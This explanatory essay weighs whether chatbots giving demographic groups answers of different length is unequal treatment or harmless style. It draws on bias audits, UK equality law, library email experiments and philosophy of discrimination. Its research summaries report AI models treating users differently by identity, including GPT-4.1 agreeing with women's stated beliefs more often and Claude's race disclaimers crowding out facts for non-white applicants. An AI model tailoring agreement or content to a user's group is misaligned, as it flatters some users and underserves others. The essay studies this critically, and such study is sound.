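# Differences in Chatbot Answer Length Between Demographic Groups: Unequal Treatment or Harmless Style?

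## What is being compared when answers differ in length

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to reply to what users type. The same question can get a reply of two sentences or two pages, depending on its wording, on chance, and sometimes on information the model has about the user. Researchers who audit these systems for bias used to look mainly at refusals and stereotypes. Some now also count words to see whether answer length differs between women and men, or between people of different ages, religions and origins. People disagree about whether such a difference would be unequal treatment or harmless style, partly because "a longer answer" can mean several things.

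### Length, elaboration and content

Suppose two users ask the same chatbot the same question: how can they dispute a phone bill after the company charged them twice this month? One gets a 90-word answer and the other gets 180 words. So far we know only that the answers differ in response length, meaning the number of words. The extra 90 words might explain where to complain if the company refuses a refund, or they might apologize for the inconvenience, restate the question and wish the user good luck.

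Two more terms help to tell these cases apart. Elaboration is how far an answer develops its points with reasons, options, examples and caveats. Content is the information in the answer, which we can measure by counting information nuggets. These are distinct, useful pieces of information, such as "ask for a reference number when you call". Length, elaboration and content usually rise together, but they can vary separately. Here are four invented answers to the billing question.

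| Answer | Words | Nuggets | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, plainly stated | 90 | 4 | Low |
| The same four steps, plus an apology, some repetition and good wishes | 180 | 4 | Low |
| Eight steps, plainly stated | 180 | 8 | Low |
| Four steps, each with the reason for it | 180 | 8 | High |

The answers in the top two rows differ only in length, those in the middle two only in content, and those in the bottom two only in elaboration (each reason counts as a separate nugget). A user who got the second answer instead of the first would have twice as much to read but nothing more to act on.

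In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) tried to measure length and content separately. Veldanda asked five models to explain decisions about fictional people, then scored each explanation by its word count and by its "elaboration depth", meaning the number of distinct reasons in it. Software counted the reasons by converting each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouping similar sentences. This method is rough, since it presumably counts a polite closing line as a reason, and Veldanda did not check the scores against human readers.

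An answer can also lose content when its length is capped. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had models write explanations of up to 250 words for people whom a prediction program had rated unfavorably, among them law school applicants. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew an applicant's race, it often added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role in the decision, for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. The disclaimers took up room, and explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the secondary facts in their files, compared with 28.0% when the researchers withheld race. Comparing word counts would not have revealed this loss. It was small in absolute terms, since each file held only three secondary facts and the model still covered the three main ones every time.

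Answers of the same length can also differ in tone, so equal length is poor evidence of equal answers. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to give career advice in about 120 to 150 words and changed only a sentence stating the user's age, gender and origin. Average length stayed between 146 and 156 words for every group, but GPT-4 used hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" 0.73 to 0.77 times per 100 words with younger men and 0.40 times with older US-born women. The researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and they call the result exploratory.

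### Answers to a person and texts about a person

In the billing example, the person who might lose out is the user, but in much of the research it is somebody else. Veldanda's paper opens with an illustration, not a finding, in which an automated system rejects two equally qualified job candidates, neither of whom typed anything into the model. The candidate with a white man's name is told what leadership experience is missing and invited to try again after gaining it, while the candidate with a Black woman's name gets one curt sentence.

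*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of user names, distinguishes "first-person" fairness, which is fairness towards the user, from "third-person" fairness, which is at stake when an institution uses a model to judge people. The distinction matters for length because users can ask for a longer answer or say that they prefer short ones. A rejected applicant can usually do neither, because the employer or lender wrote the instructions, so it is much harder to defend a short rejection letter by saying that its reader prefers brevity.

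Some texts fall between answers to a user and texts about a person. The explanations that Van den Bulck and colleagues studied address the applicant as "you", but the applicant never asked the model for anything. When comparing length, they belong with texts about a person, because the reader's wishes didn't shape them. Findings about one kind of text don't automatically apply to the other. A model that writes less detailed rejection letters for one group may still answer that group's questions about phone bills as fully as anyone else's.

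### Two ways to compare groups

Researchers can test whether group membership affects an answer by sending a chatbot the same request twice and changing only an identity cue. The two answers are called a counterfactual pair. An identity cue is anything that indicates to the model who a person is or may be, such as a name, a stated trait, a stored memory or a dialect. In the billing example, researchers would send the same question once with the name Daniel in the chatbot's memory and once with Danielle.

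A single pair shows very little because chatbots generate text partly at random. Daniel might get 90 words on Monday and 180 on Tuesday for the same question. Researchers need many pairs to separate an effect of the name from this random variation. Even then, it can be hard to tell which feature of the name caused the effect. Veldanda points out that a name carries several signals at once, including cultural background, apparent social class and how often the name turns up in the model's training text. Sex or race may therefore be only part of what differs between two names.

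A deeper difficulty arises with the "but for" test of discrimination, which asks whether a person would have escaped the disadvantage if only the trait in question had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry describes an objection by the philosopher Lily Hu that someone has to choose which features to hold constant, and some of those features are bound up with the trait itself. If women and men on average phrase billing complaints differently, for example, a researcher testing a chatbot has to decide whether to change the phrasing along with the name. Keeping the phrasing fixed isolates the effect of the name, but it also means comparing Daniel with a Danielle who writes exactly as he does, which real women named Danielle may not do.

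The alternative is an observational study, which compares the answers real users get to the messages they write themselves. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses this method on the responses of AI companions to different subgroups of users. In one exploratory result, when users voiced a belief, GPT-4.1 agreed with women more often than with men, by 19 percentage points. The women and men may have voiced different beliefs, though, or voiced them in different ways. Similarly, an observed gap in length may come from the model's picture of the user or from one group asking shorter or simpler questions.

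Eloundou and colleagues concede that swapping names cannot detect biases that arise because groups write in different styles and about different topics. Observational comparisons can detect those biases but cannot establish their cause. Van den Bulck and colleagues combined the two approaches by generating each explanation with the applicant's trait disclosed, withheld and swapped. When they hid age from GPT-4o mini, its explanations still mentioned more secondary facts for older credit applicants than for younger ones (3.1% against 1.0%). The extra facts were mostly years in a job and credit history, which tend to be longer for older people, so the difference came from other information in the file rather than from a stated age.

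### Three claims inside "unequal treatment"

Someone who says that a chatbot treats two groups unequally may mean that it treats them differently, treats one worse, or treats one as less important. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

A reliable gap in length is enough to show different treatment. But as Andrew Altman observes in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on discrimination, differential treatment is symmetrical, because each group is treated differently from the other. Yet nobody concludes that racial segregation discriminated against white Americans. Altman therefore ties discrimination to disadvantage, not difference. In the billing example, we can't tell from the gap between 90 and 180 words which user was disadvantaged. If the longer answer is mostly padding, the user who received it is worse off.

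To claim worse treatment, one has to show that the short answer leaves its reader at a disadvantage, which can be relative. Altman's example is the quota that Harvard once placed on Jewish students. The university still offered Jewish applicants a valuable chance of admission, but a smaller one than it offered Christians. A 90-word answer can likewise be useful and still be worse than the longer one. A person can also be disadvantaged even if things turn out well later. The newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes local from global disadvantage, using the case of a woman who loses her job because of her sex and then finds a better one. Losing the job is a local disadvantage, even though she is no worse off overall. A user who gets a thin answer and wins the refund anyway is in a similar position, on a much smaller scale.

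The third, stronger claim is that the chatbot, or the company behind it, gives one group's interests less weight. Philosophers who think discrimination is wrong disagree about whether it is wrong because of the harm it does, the disrespect it shows or the message it conveys. On any of these views, word counts alone cannot establish the claim. An accident of training might shorten a chatbot's answers to one group and leave that group worse served, even though nobody thought less of the group.

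### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under section 13 of the United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010*, direct discrimination means treating someone "less favourably" than others because of a protected characteristic. The corresponding term in US law is disparate treatment. The Act protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race, religion or belief, and sex. Suppose a chatbot has stored the fact that a user is a woman, and for that reason it leaves out how to escalate a billing complaint, which it would have explained to a man. This would be direct discrimination under the Act even if no one intended it. If the chatbot had left out only the apology and the good wishes, her answer would still be shorter, but she would probably have no discrimination claim, because losing those courtesies is unlikely to count as being treated "less favourably".

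Age is a partial exception. The Act allows less favourable treatment because of age if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, a defence that is not available under section 13 for sex or race. Someone could at least try to defend shorter answers for older users on that ground.

Indirect discrimination arises from a rule that applies to everybody. Section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 covers a "provision, criterion or practice" that puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies it can show that it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. The nearest US term is disparate impact. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a shift pattern that a mother cannot work because of childcare. The employer applies it to all staff, but it puts women at a particular disadvantage because they are more likely to look after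 children. Similarly, a chatbot might match the length of its answers to the length of the questions. People writing in a second language may keep their questions short, and they would then get shorter answers on average, even if the chatbot never identifies where they come from. Whether that counts as indirect discrimination depends on whether the shorter answers put them at a disadvantage and how well the matching rule can be justified.

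The line between direct and indirect discrimination is not always clear. In the newer Stanford entry's account, discrimination is direct when the explanation for the disadvantage involves some representation of the person's trait, and indirect when it does not. A model that gave shorter answers to users writing in a dialect only one group speaks would fit neither description well, because it would single out the group perfectly without ever representing it as a group. Some philosophers put such perfect proxies in a separate category.

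### Where the two positions part

Researchers' measures already treat differences in answer length in opposite ways. Veldanda lists differences in length and elaboration first among the ways an explanation can be unfair. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes a grading guide for measuring how much an answer changes when the user's identity markers are removed, and the guide excludes all differences in length or level of detail. The same pair of billing answers could therefore fail one audit and pass the other.

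Few authors argue about length directly, so the two positions here are inferred from related debates. One is that a chatbot that gives a group shorter or less developed answers gives that group worse service, and so treats it unequally even though it answers everyone. The other is that the length of an answer should depend on what the user wants and asks for, and that a difference between groups is harmless style unless it deprives someone of information they needed. The positions differ on three questions of fact: whether chatbots do give some groups shorter answers once chance is ruled out, whether the extra words help the people who get them, and whether the difference depends on the person asking or on the request they wrote.

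## The case that shorter answers are worse service

The case that shorter answers are worse service starts from the fact that, in an ordinary chat, the answer is all the help the user gets. If two people use the same chatbot at the same price to ask how to dispute a phone bill, and only one answer explains what to do when the company refuses a refund, the person who got the other answer has had less help.

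### The argument step by step

The argument is a reconstruction from research on customer service and on fairness in machine learning. It has four premises:

1. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the answer is the service.
2. Elaboration makes an answer more useful, because it carries reasons, options and warnings.
3. A chatbot gives one group less elaborate answers than it gives another.
4. The group that gets less did not ask for less.

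If all four are true, the group with the less elaborate answers gets less of the service.

Premise 1 fits chatbots better than it fits most services. Besides answers, a bank clerk offers promptness, courtesy and somebody to go back to when things go wrong. *Service equality in virtual reference* (Shachaf, Oltmann and Horowitz, 2008) repeats a list of service qualities that the marketing scholar A. Parasuraman drew up in 1985, which includes explanations as well as accuracy, promptness and courtesy. A chatbot replies to everyone within seconds and is polite to nearly everyone, so most remaining differences would show in the content of its answers.

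One objection to premise 1 is that the service is the whole conversation, since a user who finds an answer too brief can ask for more. But this only helps users who can tell that something is missing. Someone who has never heard of an ombudsman, an official who settles disputes between companies and customers, is unlikely to ask whether one exists.

The other premises face objections too. Premise 2 fails if the extra words are mostly padding. Premise 3 fails if the measured gaps come from chance or appear in only a few models. Premise 4 fails if the group that gets shorter answers prefers them or writes requests that call for less.

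### Quality-of-service harm

The argument describes what machine-learning researchers call a quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works less well for one group than for another, even though both have access to it. In a 2017 keynote at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the scholar Kate Crawford distinguished harms of allocation, such as a refused loan, from harms of representation, such as a demeaning stereotype. A system that works badly for some people doesn't fit neatly into either category. Microsoft's *Fairness-related harms in AI systems* treats quality of service as a separate category, with speech recognition and face detection as its examples.

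According to *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide that accompanies Fairlearn, a software toolkit for measuring unfairness, this kind of harm can occur even if nobody withholds any opportunity, resource or information. For example, two people can own the same phone with the same speech recognition, and one of them may still have to repeat every sentence. The guide also defines unfairness by its impact on people, not its cause, so a user who gets poor service doesn't have to show that anyone was prejudiced.

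Short answers are harder to classify as a quality-of-service harm than faulty speech recognition is. A transcript can be checked against the words the speaker said, but there is no agreed length for advice about a phone bill, so a critic first has to say what the answer should have contained. If the short answer leaves out the address for complaints, the chatbot has also withheld information, which Fairlearn counts as an allocation harm. Fairlearn acknowledges that the categories overlap, and the missing address matters more to the user than which category applies.

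Fairlearn also gives a formal test that it links to quality of service, called bounded group loss:

E[loss(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ, for every group a

Here f(X) is the system's output, Y is the correct result, and the loss measures how far the output is from Y. E stands for the average, and ζ is a preset ceiling. The average loss must stay under that ceiling in every group.

Fairlearn's bounded group loss test is meant for predictions, but it can also be applied to answers if the loss is the number of useful nuggets an answer lacks. Suppose the ceiling is two missing nuggets, and women's answers lack 1.8 on average while men's lack 0.4. The chatbot passes, although women miss more than four times as much. The test sets a minimum standard, whereas the worse-service argument is about the gap between groups. Fairlearn's disparity metrics fit that argument better because they compare groups directly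 and would show the difference of 1.4.

### How librarians answered strangers' emails

Long before chatbots, libraries answered questions by email, and researchers tested whether the sender's name affected the answers. For *Beneath the Wires* (2006), Shachaf and Horowitz invited 123 members of the Association of Research Libraries, a group of large North American research libraries, and 23 agreed to take part. In autumn 2005, each library received one question a week for six weeks, each from a different invented person, for a total of 138 questions.

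Most libraries answer three of the five kinds of question for anybody. These were about the title of a dissertation, the origin of a university team's name, and the city's population in 1963 and 1993. The other two kinds included requests for copies of articles, which many libraries won't send to outsiders. Within each kind, the questions differed only in the sender's name and in details specific to each library. The libraries sent back 170 messages, some of them automatic or preliminary.

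| Name on the email | Average wait for a reply (days) | Messages that answered the question |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Anderson | 1.49 | 10 of 26 |
| Moshe Cohen | 0.42 | 8 of 25 |
| Rosa Manuz | 1.03 | 10 of 29 |
| Chang Su | 0.55 | 6 of 27 |
| Latoya Johnson | 3.4 | 6 of 31 |
| Ahmed Ibrahim | 3.6 | 5 of 32 |

Shachaf and Horowitz concluded that librarians had discriminated against Arabs and African Americans, but only the difference in waiting times was statistically significant, and even that is hard to interpret. Mary's and Latoya's emails went out at weekends, so their waits are comparable only with each other, and the difference between them was not significant. The difference between Ahmed and Mary was not significant either. Emails under each name also went to all 23 libraries in a separate week, so a busy week would have looked like discrimination against that week's sender.

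Shachaf and Horowitz measured the length of replies in the journal version of their study, *Are virtual reference services color blind?* (2006). In *Virtual Racism Rears its Head*, a review of that article, Furlan (2007) reports that Mary and Moshe received far longer replies than the other four, but gives no word counts. This is the library finding closest to the chatbot question, and it doesn't match the other results well. Rosa's share of messages with an answer was among the highest, and Chang waited only about half a day, yet both were in the group with shorter replies. If longer replies went with better service, Rosa's and Chang's should have been closer in length to Mary's and Moshe's.

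Furlan also urges caution because the researchers did not say whether the people who coded the replies could see the names, and had not checked that readers would interpret the names as intended. They also relied on averages, which a few very late replies can distort, and some replies to Ahmed arrived on the 31st day.

Two years later Shachaf and colleagues published a larger study of 676 questions and called the earlier one a pilot. They sent 324 questions, apparently including the original 138, to 54 university libraries and the other 352 to 88 public libraries. For the newer university emails, they changed the schedule to send messages under all six names in the same week. They found no significant difference in waiting time, accuracy or completeness. At university libraries, Ahmed's average wait was now 15 hours and Mary's was 31.

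The only significant difference was that librarians greeted Chang Su by first name less often, in 9 of 54 cases compared with at least 20 for everyone else. The researchers suggest that librarians were unsure which of the two names was the first name.

This time they recorded whether replies were complete but did not compare their length. Completeness is arguably better evidence for the worse-service argument. At public libraries, for example, a complete answer about a town's population had to give both the figure and its source. A librarian could do that in one sentence, while a long, friendly reply without the source would be incomplete.

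The lack of significant differences doesn't show that librarians treated everyone alike. Public libraries didn't answer 46 of 176 emails from Black-sounding names and 48 of 176 from white-sounding names. With samples that small, the margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a gap of four or five points. Shachaf and colleagues also caution that library managers had to consent beforehand, which may have attracted libraries confident of their fairness, and that real users differ in spelling and writing style as well as in name.

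In 2021 Hamer repeated the experiment at 24 university libraries in England, with six women's names and 144 questions. Goldstein (2022), in *Uneven Adherence to Professional Guidelines and Potential Ethnic Bias in Service Provision*, summarizes the results. Ebunoluwa Nweke, whose name Hamer chose to suggest a Black African woman, was the least likely to get a reply or an answer. Zhao Jinghua received the best service overall, better than Hazel Oakland, the white British name, though librarians often got Zhao's name wrong.

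Hamer scored each reply on 27 features from professional guidelines. Some of them show that length and helpfulness are only loosely connected. About 20% of replies restated the question, which adds length but tells the user little. Only 11% contained anything to help users find information themselves next time. Hamer saw evidence of unconscious bias, but Goldstein calls that premature because 158 messages across six names are too few to separate bias from the ordinary variation between librarians.

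Larger experiments give a clearer picture. Vladoiu, Fichman and Liu (2023), in *Gender and racial bias in email reference services*, sent 1,960 requests to 505 American libraries and found equitable service overall, with occasional favor towards white women and, at university libraries, Black men. (*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025), which tests chatbots as librarians, nevertheless cites this study as evidence of disparities.)

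For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2017), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed 19,079 American public offices, including 4,894 libraries, with simple questions such as when the office was open. Offices answered 71.7% of emails from white-sounding names and 68.0% of those from Black-sounding names. Among libraries, the gap was about four percentage points. Replies to Black-sounding names were also less likely to greet the sender politely.

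Yet those replies were no shorter. The average reply was 171 words long, and the difference by race was a tenth of a word, with a margin of error of less than four words either way. Giulietti and colleagues suspect that a librarian who ignores emails from Black people would also be less forthcoming in other dealings with them. Their word counts don't support this, but they don't refute it either, because a question about opening hours leaves little room to be forthcoming, and the least helpful officials may have dropped out of the comparison by not replying.

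These experiments support the idea behind quality-of-service harm better than they support a claim about length. People who answer strangers sometimes treat them differently because of a name. The best evidence is about whether they reply at all. In *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025), race predicted who got a response across 18,000 requests for research articles. But a chatbot nearly always replies, so this kind of discrimination has no close counterpart in chatbots. Evidence that people write shorter replies to some groups comes mainly from the 138-email pilot, and the largest experiment found no difference.

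### What would make a shorter answer wrong

Even if a chatbot serves one group less well, showing that this is wrongful discrimination requires a further argument. Three philosophers offer different accounts of what makes discrimination wrong. None of them wrote about the length of chatbot answers, so the applications of their accounts here are reconstructions.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. This harm matters more when they are already badly off. His view fits the worse-service argument most naturally. If a woman loses a £40 refund because the chatbot left out how to appeal, she has been harmed, and the harm matters more if she is poor. If she already knew how to appeal, the omission did not harm her.

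It is hard to say whether the shorter answer cost the woman her £40 refund, because we don't know what a fair chatbot would have done. It might have given everyone the longer answer, but it might also have given everyone the shorter one, and then she would have lost the refund anyway. Similarly, a company could respond to an audit by shortening men's answers, which would close the gap without helping any women.

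Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans, meaning that it treats someone as having lesser moral worth. One of Hellman's examples is a school principal who seats Black students on one side of a hall and white students on the other. Dividing the same students alphabetically would be harmless. The difference is what separation by race means in a society with a history of segregation, regardless of the principal's motives or whether any student feels insulted.

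On this view, a chatbot can wrong a woman without depriving her of anything. Suppose it gives her every step of the billing complaint but adds that she may want a man in the family to check the sums. Her answer is longer than a man's and contains all the same information, yet it is demeaning. A shortfall that can only be detected statistically is a much weaker example of demeaning treatment. Hellman doesn't require the victim to notice, but it is hard to see what leaving out a few sentences expresses when neither the user nor anyone around her could recognize the omission as a slight.

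Sophia Moreau argues in *Faces of Inequality* (2020) that discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in several ways. It can keep a group subordinate. It can deny people a basic good, something they need to take part in society as equals. It can also restrict their "deliberative freedom", the freedom to decide how to live without constantly having to allow for other people's assumptions about their race, sex or similar traits.

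Deliberative freedom accounts for a burden that the other two accounts can miss. A woman might learn that she gets fuller technical answers if she hides her name or begins by saying that she is an engineer. She then gets the same answers as a man, so she suffers little harm, and nothing in the answers demeans her. But unlike him, she has to plan around her sex every time she asks a question. Under the basic good account, missing advice about registering to vote would be serious even if the user would not have voted, while missing tips about houseplants would not.

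The three accounts differ most clearly when the unequal treatment is accidental. Suppose a fault in training makes answers to one ethnic group omit appeal procedures, and people lose money without finding out why. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, the result is wrong because of the losses. Hellman's account gives little reason to call it wrong, since the omission has no obvious social meaning. On Moreau's account, it depends on whether the missing advice concerned something basic or its absence helped keep the group in a lower position. The worse-service argument is therefore strongest when it is based on harm, so its defenders have to show how the missing words would have helped someone.

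### Small losses over millions of answers

A shorter answer would usually do very little harm. Defenders of the worse-service argument can reply that chatbots answer so many questions that these small losses may still matter in total.

The reply is stronger than it first looks, because very different patterns can produce the same average. Suppose a chatbot's answers to women are three words shorter on average than its answers to men. It might trim a few polite words every time, or it might treat both sexes identically in 49 answers out of 50 and leave out a 150-word passage about the deadline for complaints in the fiftieth. If women ask ten million questions a day, the second pattern omits such a passage 200,000 times a day. If just one omission in a thousand makes someone miss a deadline, 200 women miss one each day.

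Small losses can also add up for the same person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too slight to feel, but together they cause agony. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that does serious harm, even if its own effect is imperceptible. Someone who asks a chatbot about health, money and work for years might lose out in a similar way, but only if the omissions add up, and missing courtesies probably don't.

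Scale also makes a bias harder to escape. A person who gets a curt reply from one librarian can try another, who may not share the first one's prejudice. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that when many employers or lenders use the same algorithm, its arbitrary mistakes can shut the same people out everywhere. Similarly, if many chatbot services run on one language model, a user who switches services may get the same thin answer.

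Giulietti and colleagues suggest that even minor episodes of discrimination may also erode a person's trust in public institutions. This applies less easily to chatbots, because people know when their email goes unanswered but rarely see what answer a chatbot would have given somebody else.

Critics may object that some losses are too trivial to count, no matter how many people suffer them. The best-known support for this is a case in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), in which a man named Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his.

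But Scanlon's example is about weighing many small losses against one large one, and nobody here faces a loss like Jones's. Fixing the gap would mean some extra work for the company and more reading for some users. Since the burdens on both sides are small, it seems reasonable to consider how many people bear them.

Small losses also add up for people who get longer answers. At 240 words a minute, a common reading speed, 60 words of padding take 15 seconds to read, which comes to more than 4,000 hours over a million answers. The argument from scale only multiplies a loss that has already been shown. To use it against a chatbot, an auditor would have to find warnings and options missing from the shorter answers, which average word counts don't reveal.

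## The case that answer length should follow what users want

A shorter answer can be the better one. Suppose Daniel only wants the number to call about his phone bill, while Danielle wants to understand how disputes work before she complains. If a chatbot gives each of them 130 words, he has to hunt for the number and her explanation stops halfway. Both would be better off if he got 40 words and she got 220. If women wanted explanations more often than men did, a chatbot that served everyone well would write longer answers to women on average, and making the average lengths equal would make its answers worse.

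Like the worse-service argument, this argument is a reconstruction. It combines the idea that a good answer fits its reader with the idea that serving people equally well can mean giving them different things. It also depends on the factual premise that groups differ in how much they want to read, which is its least supported part.

### Why a good answer fits its reader

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how much to say. Grice saw conversation as a cooperative activity with unspoken rules. One of these, the maxim of quantity, is to say as much as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. By the same reasoning, the right length for an answer about phone bills depends on what the user is trying to do.

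Grice was less sure about the rule against saying too much, since breaking it might only waste time. But he noted that extra information can raise side issues, and that listeners may assume there is a point to it. If a chatbot adds a paragraph about fraud to an answer about a double charge, the user may start to suspect fraud. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a test for needless length, lists more ordinary drawbacks, such as scrolling and mental effort. It also cites research in which people often preferred short answers to simple questions.

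The maxim also rules out saying too little. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Readers conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, because a teacher with more to say would have said it. Users may likewise assume that a list of four steps is complete, and if there is a fifth, the short answer misleads them. Grice's standard is what the purpose requires, which isn't always what the reader wants.

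In the 1970s, the social psychologist Howard Giles began developing what became communication accommodation theory, which describes how people adjust their speech to suit a listener or to distance themselves from one. A doctor who uses technical terms with a colleague and plain words with a patient is accommodating both, and neither has reason to complain.

Giles and others also studied accommodation that goes wrong. Some caregivers speak slowly and in very simple sentences to older people who have no trouble understanding them. These caregivers are adjusting to a stereotype, and the listener may feel patronized. The theory therefore supports adjusting to the individual listener, but does not generally justify adjusting to that person's age or sex.

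### Equal treatment and treatment as an equal

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes equal treatment, which means getting the same share of something, from treatment as an equal, which means getting the same concern and respect when someone decides on the shares. Voting calls for equal treatment, because each citizen should have exactly one vote. To illustrate treatment as an equal, Dworkin imagines a parent with one dose of a drug and two sick children, one dying and the other merely uncomfortable. Tossing a coin for the dose would not show equal concern for the children, even though it would give them equal chances.

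A chatbot's answer is more like medicine than a vote, because its value depends only on how much it helps the reader. Unlike the last dose of a drug, a long answer can go to Danielle without taking anything away from Daniel. If Dworkin's distinction applies here, answers should suit users equally well, even if their lengths differ.

Let w be the number of words in an answer and w* the number that would best suit the user and question. The misfit is the distance between them, |w − w*|. Equal length requires the average w to be the same for both groups, while equal fit requires the average misfit to be the same. Suppose 100 words would suit everyone in group A and 200 would suit everyone in group B.

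| Words for A | Words for B | Misfit for A | Misfit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 150 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Giving everyone 100 words achieves equal length but serves group B badly. Giving everyone 150 words achieves both equal length and equal fit, yet group A would prefer 100 and group B would prefer 200. The last row also achieves equal fit, but only by serving everyone equally badly, so a sensible version of the equal-fit standard must also require the misfit to be small.

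An answer that is 50 words too short is probably worse than one that is 50 words too long, though the table counts them as equally bad. Danielle can skip a paragraph she doesn't need, but she can't read a warning the chatbot left out. Suppose each missing word does three times as much harm as each surplus word. A chatbot that doesn't know what a user wants then does the least harm on average by choosing a length that is enough for three-quarters of users. (If a missing word does harm b and a surplus word does harm a, the best length is enough for a share b / (a + b) of users.) So even someone who thinks length should follow preferences has a reason to want fairly full answers when the preference is unknown.

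People who grade chatbot answers for a living already consider whether the length fits the request. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgments of chatbot answers, raters judge wordiness against what the prompt calls for. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore get different ratings if their prompts call for different amounts of detail.

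But these raters fit the answer to the request rather than to the person who made it. In counterfactual pairs, both users send the same request, so if the right length depends only on the request, a chatbot that fits both users well will give them answers of the same average length. User preferences can justify a gap in these pairs only if the two groups want answers of different lengths to the same request.

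### Six models at a library desk

*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* provides some evidence that chatbots tailor their answers. Haining Wang and colleagues told six models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to act as helpful, respectful and honest university librarians. They sent the models emails based on the earlier experiments with human librarians. Each email gave an invented name and the sender's role, such as undergraduate, faculty member or outside user. Five models produced 2,500 replies each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 1,976.

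Wang and colleagues looked for differences by training classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to guess a user's demographic group from the words of the reply. If a model writes to women and men in the same way, a classifier should guess the user's sex correctly about half the time.

The classifiers did hardly better than chance on race and ethnicity. With six groups, chance is 16.7%, and the only statistically significant result was 18.6%, for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 was also the only model whose replies let the classifiers detect the sender's sex, which they guessed correctly 55% of the time. The distinguishing word was "dear", which appeared in 66% of its replies to women and 48% of its replies to men.

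Role made a much bigger difference. Classifiers could tell the six roles apart to some extent for every model, and the best classifier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 54% of the time. For example, replies to faculty used the word "research" more than replies to undergraduates did. Wang and colleagues interpret this as professional courtesy, not discrimination, though they acknowledge that staff, alumni and outsiders might feel less welcome when a model omits "Dear".

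The contrast between race and role partly reflects how clearly the emails signaled each. The emails stated the sender's role, but only the surname hinted at race, because the researchers chose first names by sex alone. They also matched surnames to racial groups at random, in proportion to census figures, so a John Wang could occasionally represent a white user. Even a model that treated racial groups differently might not have been able to tell many senders' race.

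The study also provides little information about length, with average word counts for each model, from 163 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 427 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not for each group of senders. The classifiers used the prominence of certain words in a reply, so they might have classified a reply half as long with the same mix of words in much the same way. The researchers published their data, so someone could still count the words for each group.

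The study also does not show that the tailoring suited anyone, because no faculty member or undergraduate read the replies. The models adjusted to what people in each role might be expected to want, but supporting the case for following users' preferences would require evidence of what those people actually want.

### What is known about who wants longer answers

There is little evidence about whether women, older people, less educated people or people writing in a second language want longer answers than others do. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people in 75 countries to their age, gender, education and other traits. But the researchers told the models to stay under 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings, so the ratings cannot show who would have preferred much longer answers.

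For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of these people in 2025. Individuals do seem to disagree about length: when participants described in their own words how an AI should behave, brevity versus expansiveness was one of six main dimensions on which they differed. When choosing between opening answers, they tended to pick the longer ones. However, the main results pool all participants, and the openings were only about 45 to 60 words long, so this preference doesn't show which people would want a 400-word answer.

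Kirk and colleagues also trained one version of a model on each participant's past ratings and another on everyone's ratings. Participants rated the individual version only about 1.5 points higher out of 100. This suggests that people's tastes overlap a good deal, although a model can't learn much about length from ratings of answers that were all under 50 words.

Group differences are most likely to appear by age. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom chat with two models at once and choose between them. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. But models differ in tone, accuracy and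 layout as well as length, so we can't tell what the older users disliked. Petrova and colleagues did not compare men with women or people with different levels of education.

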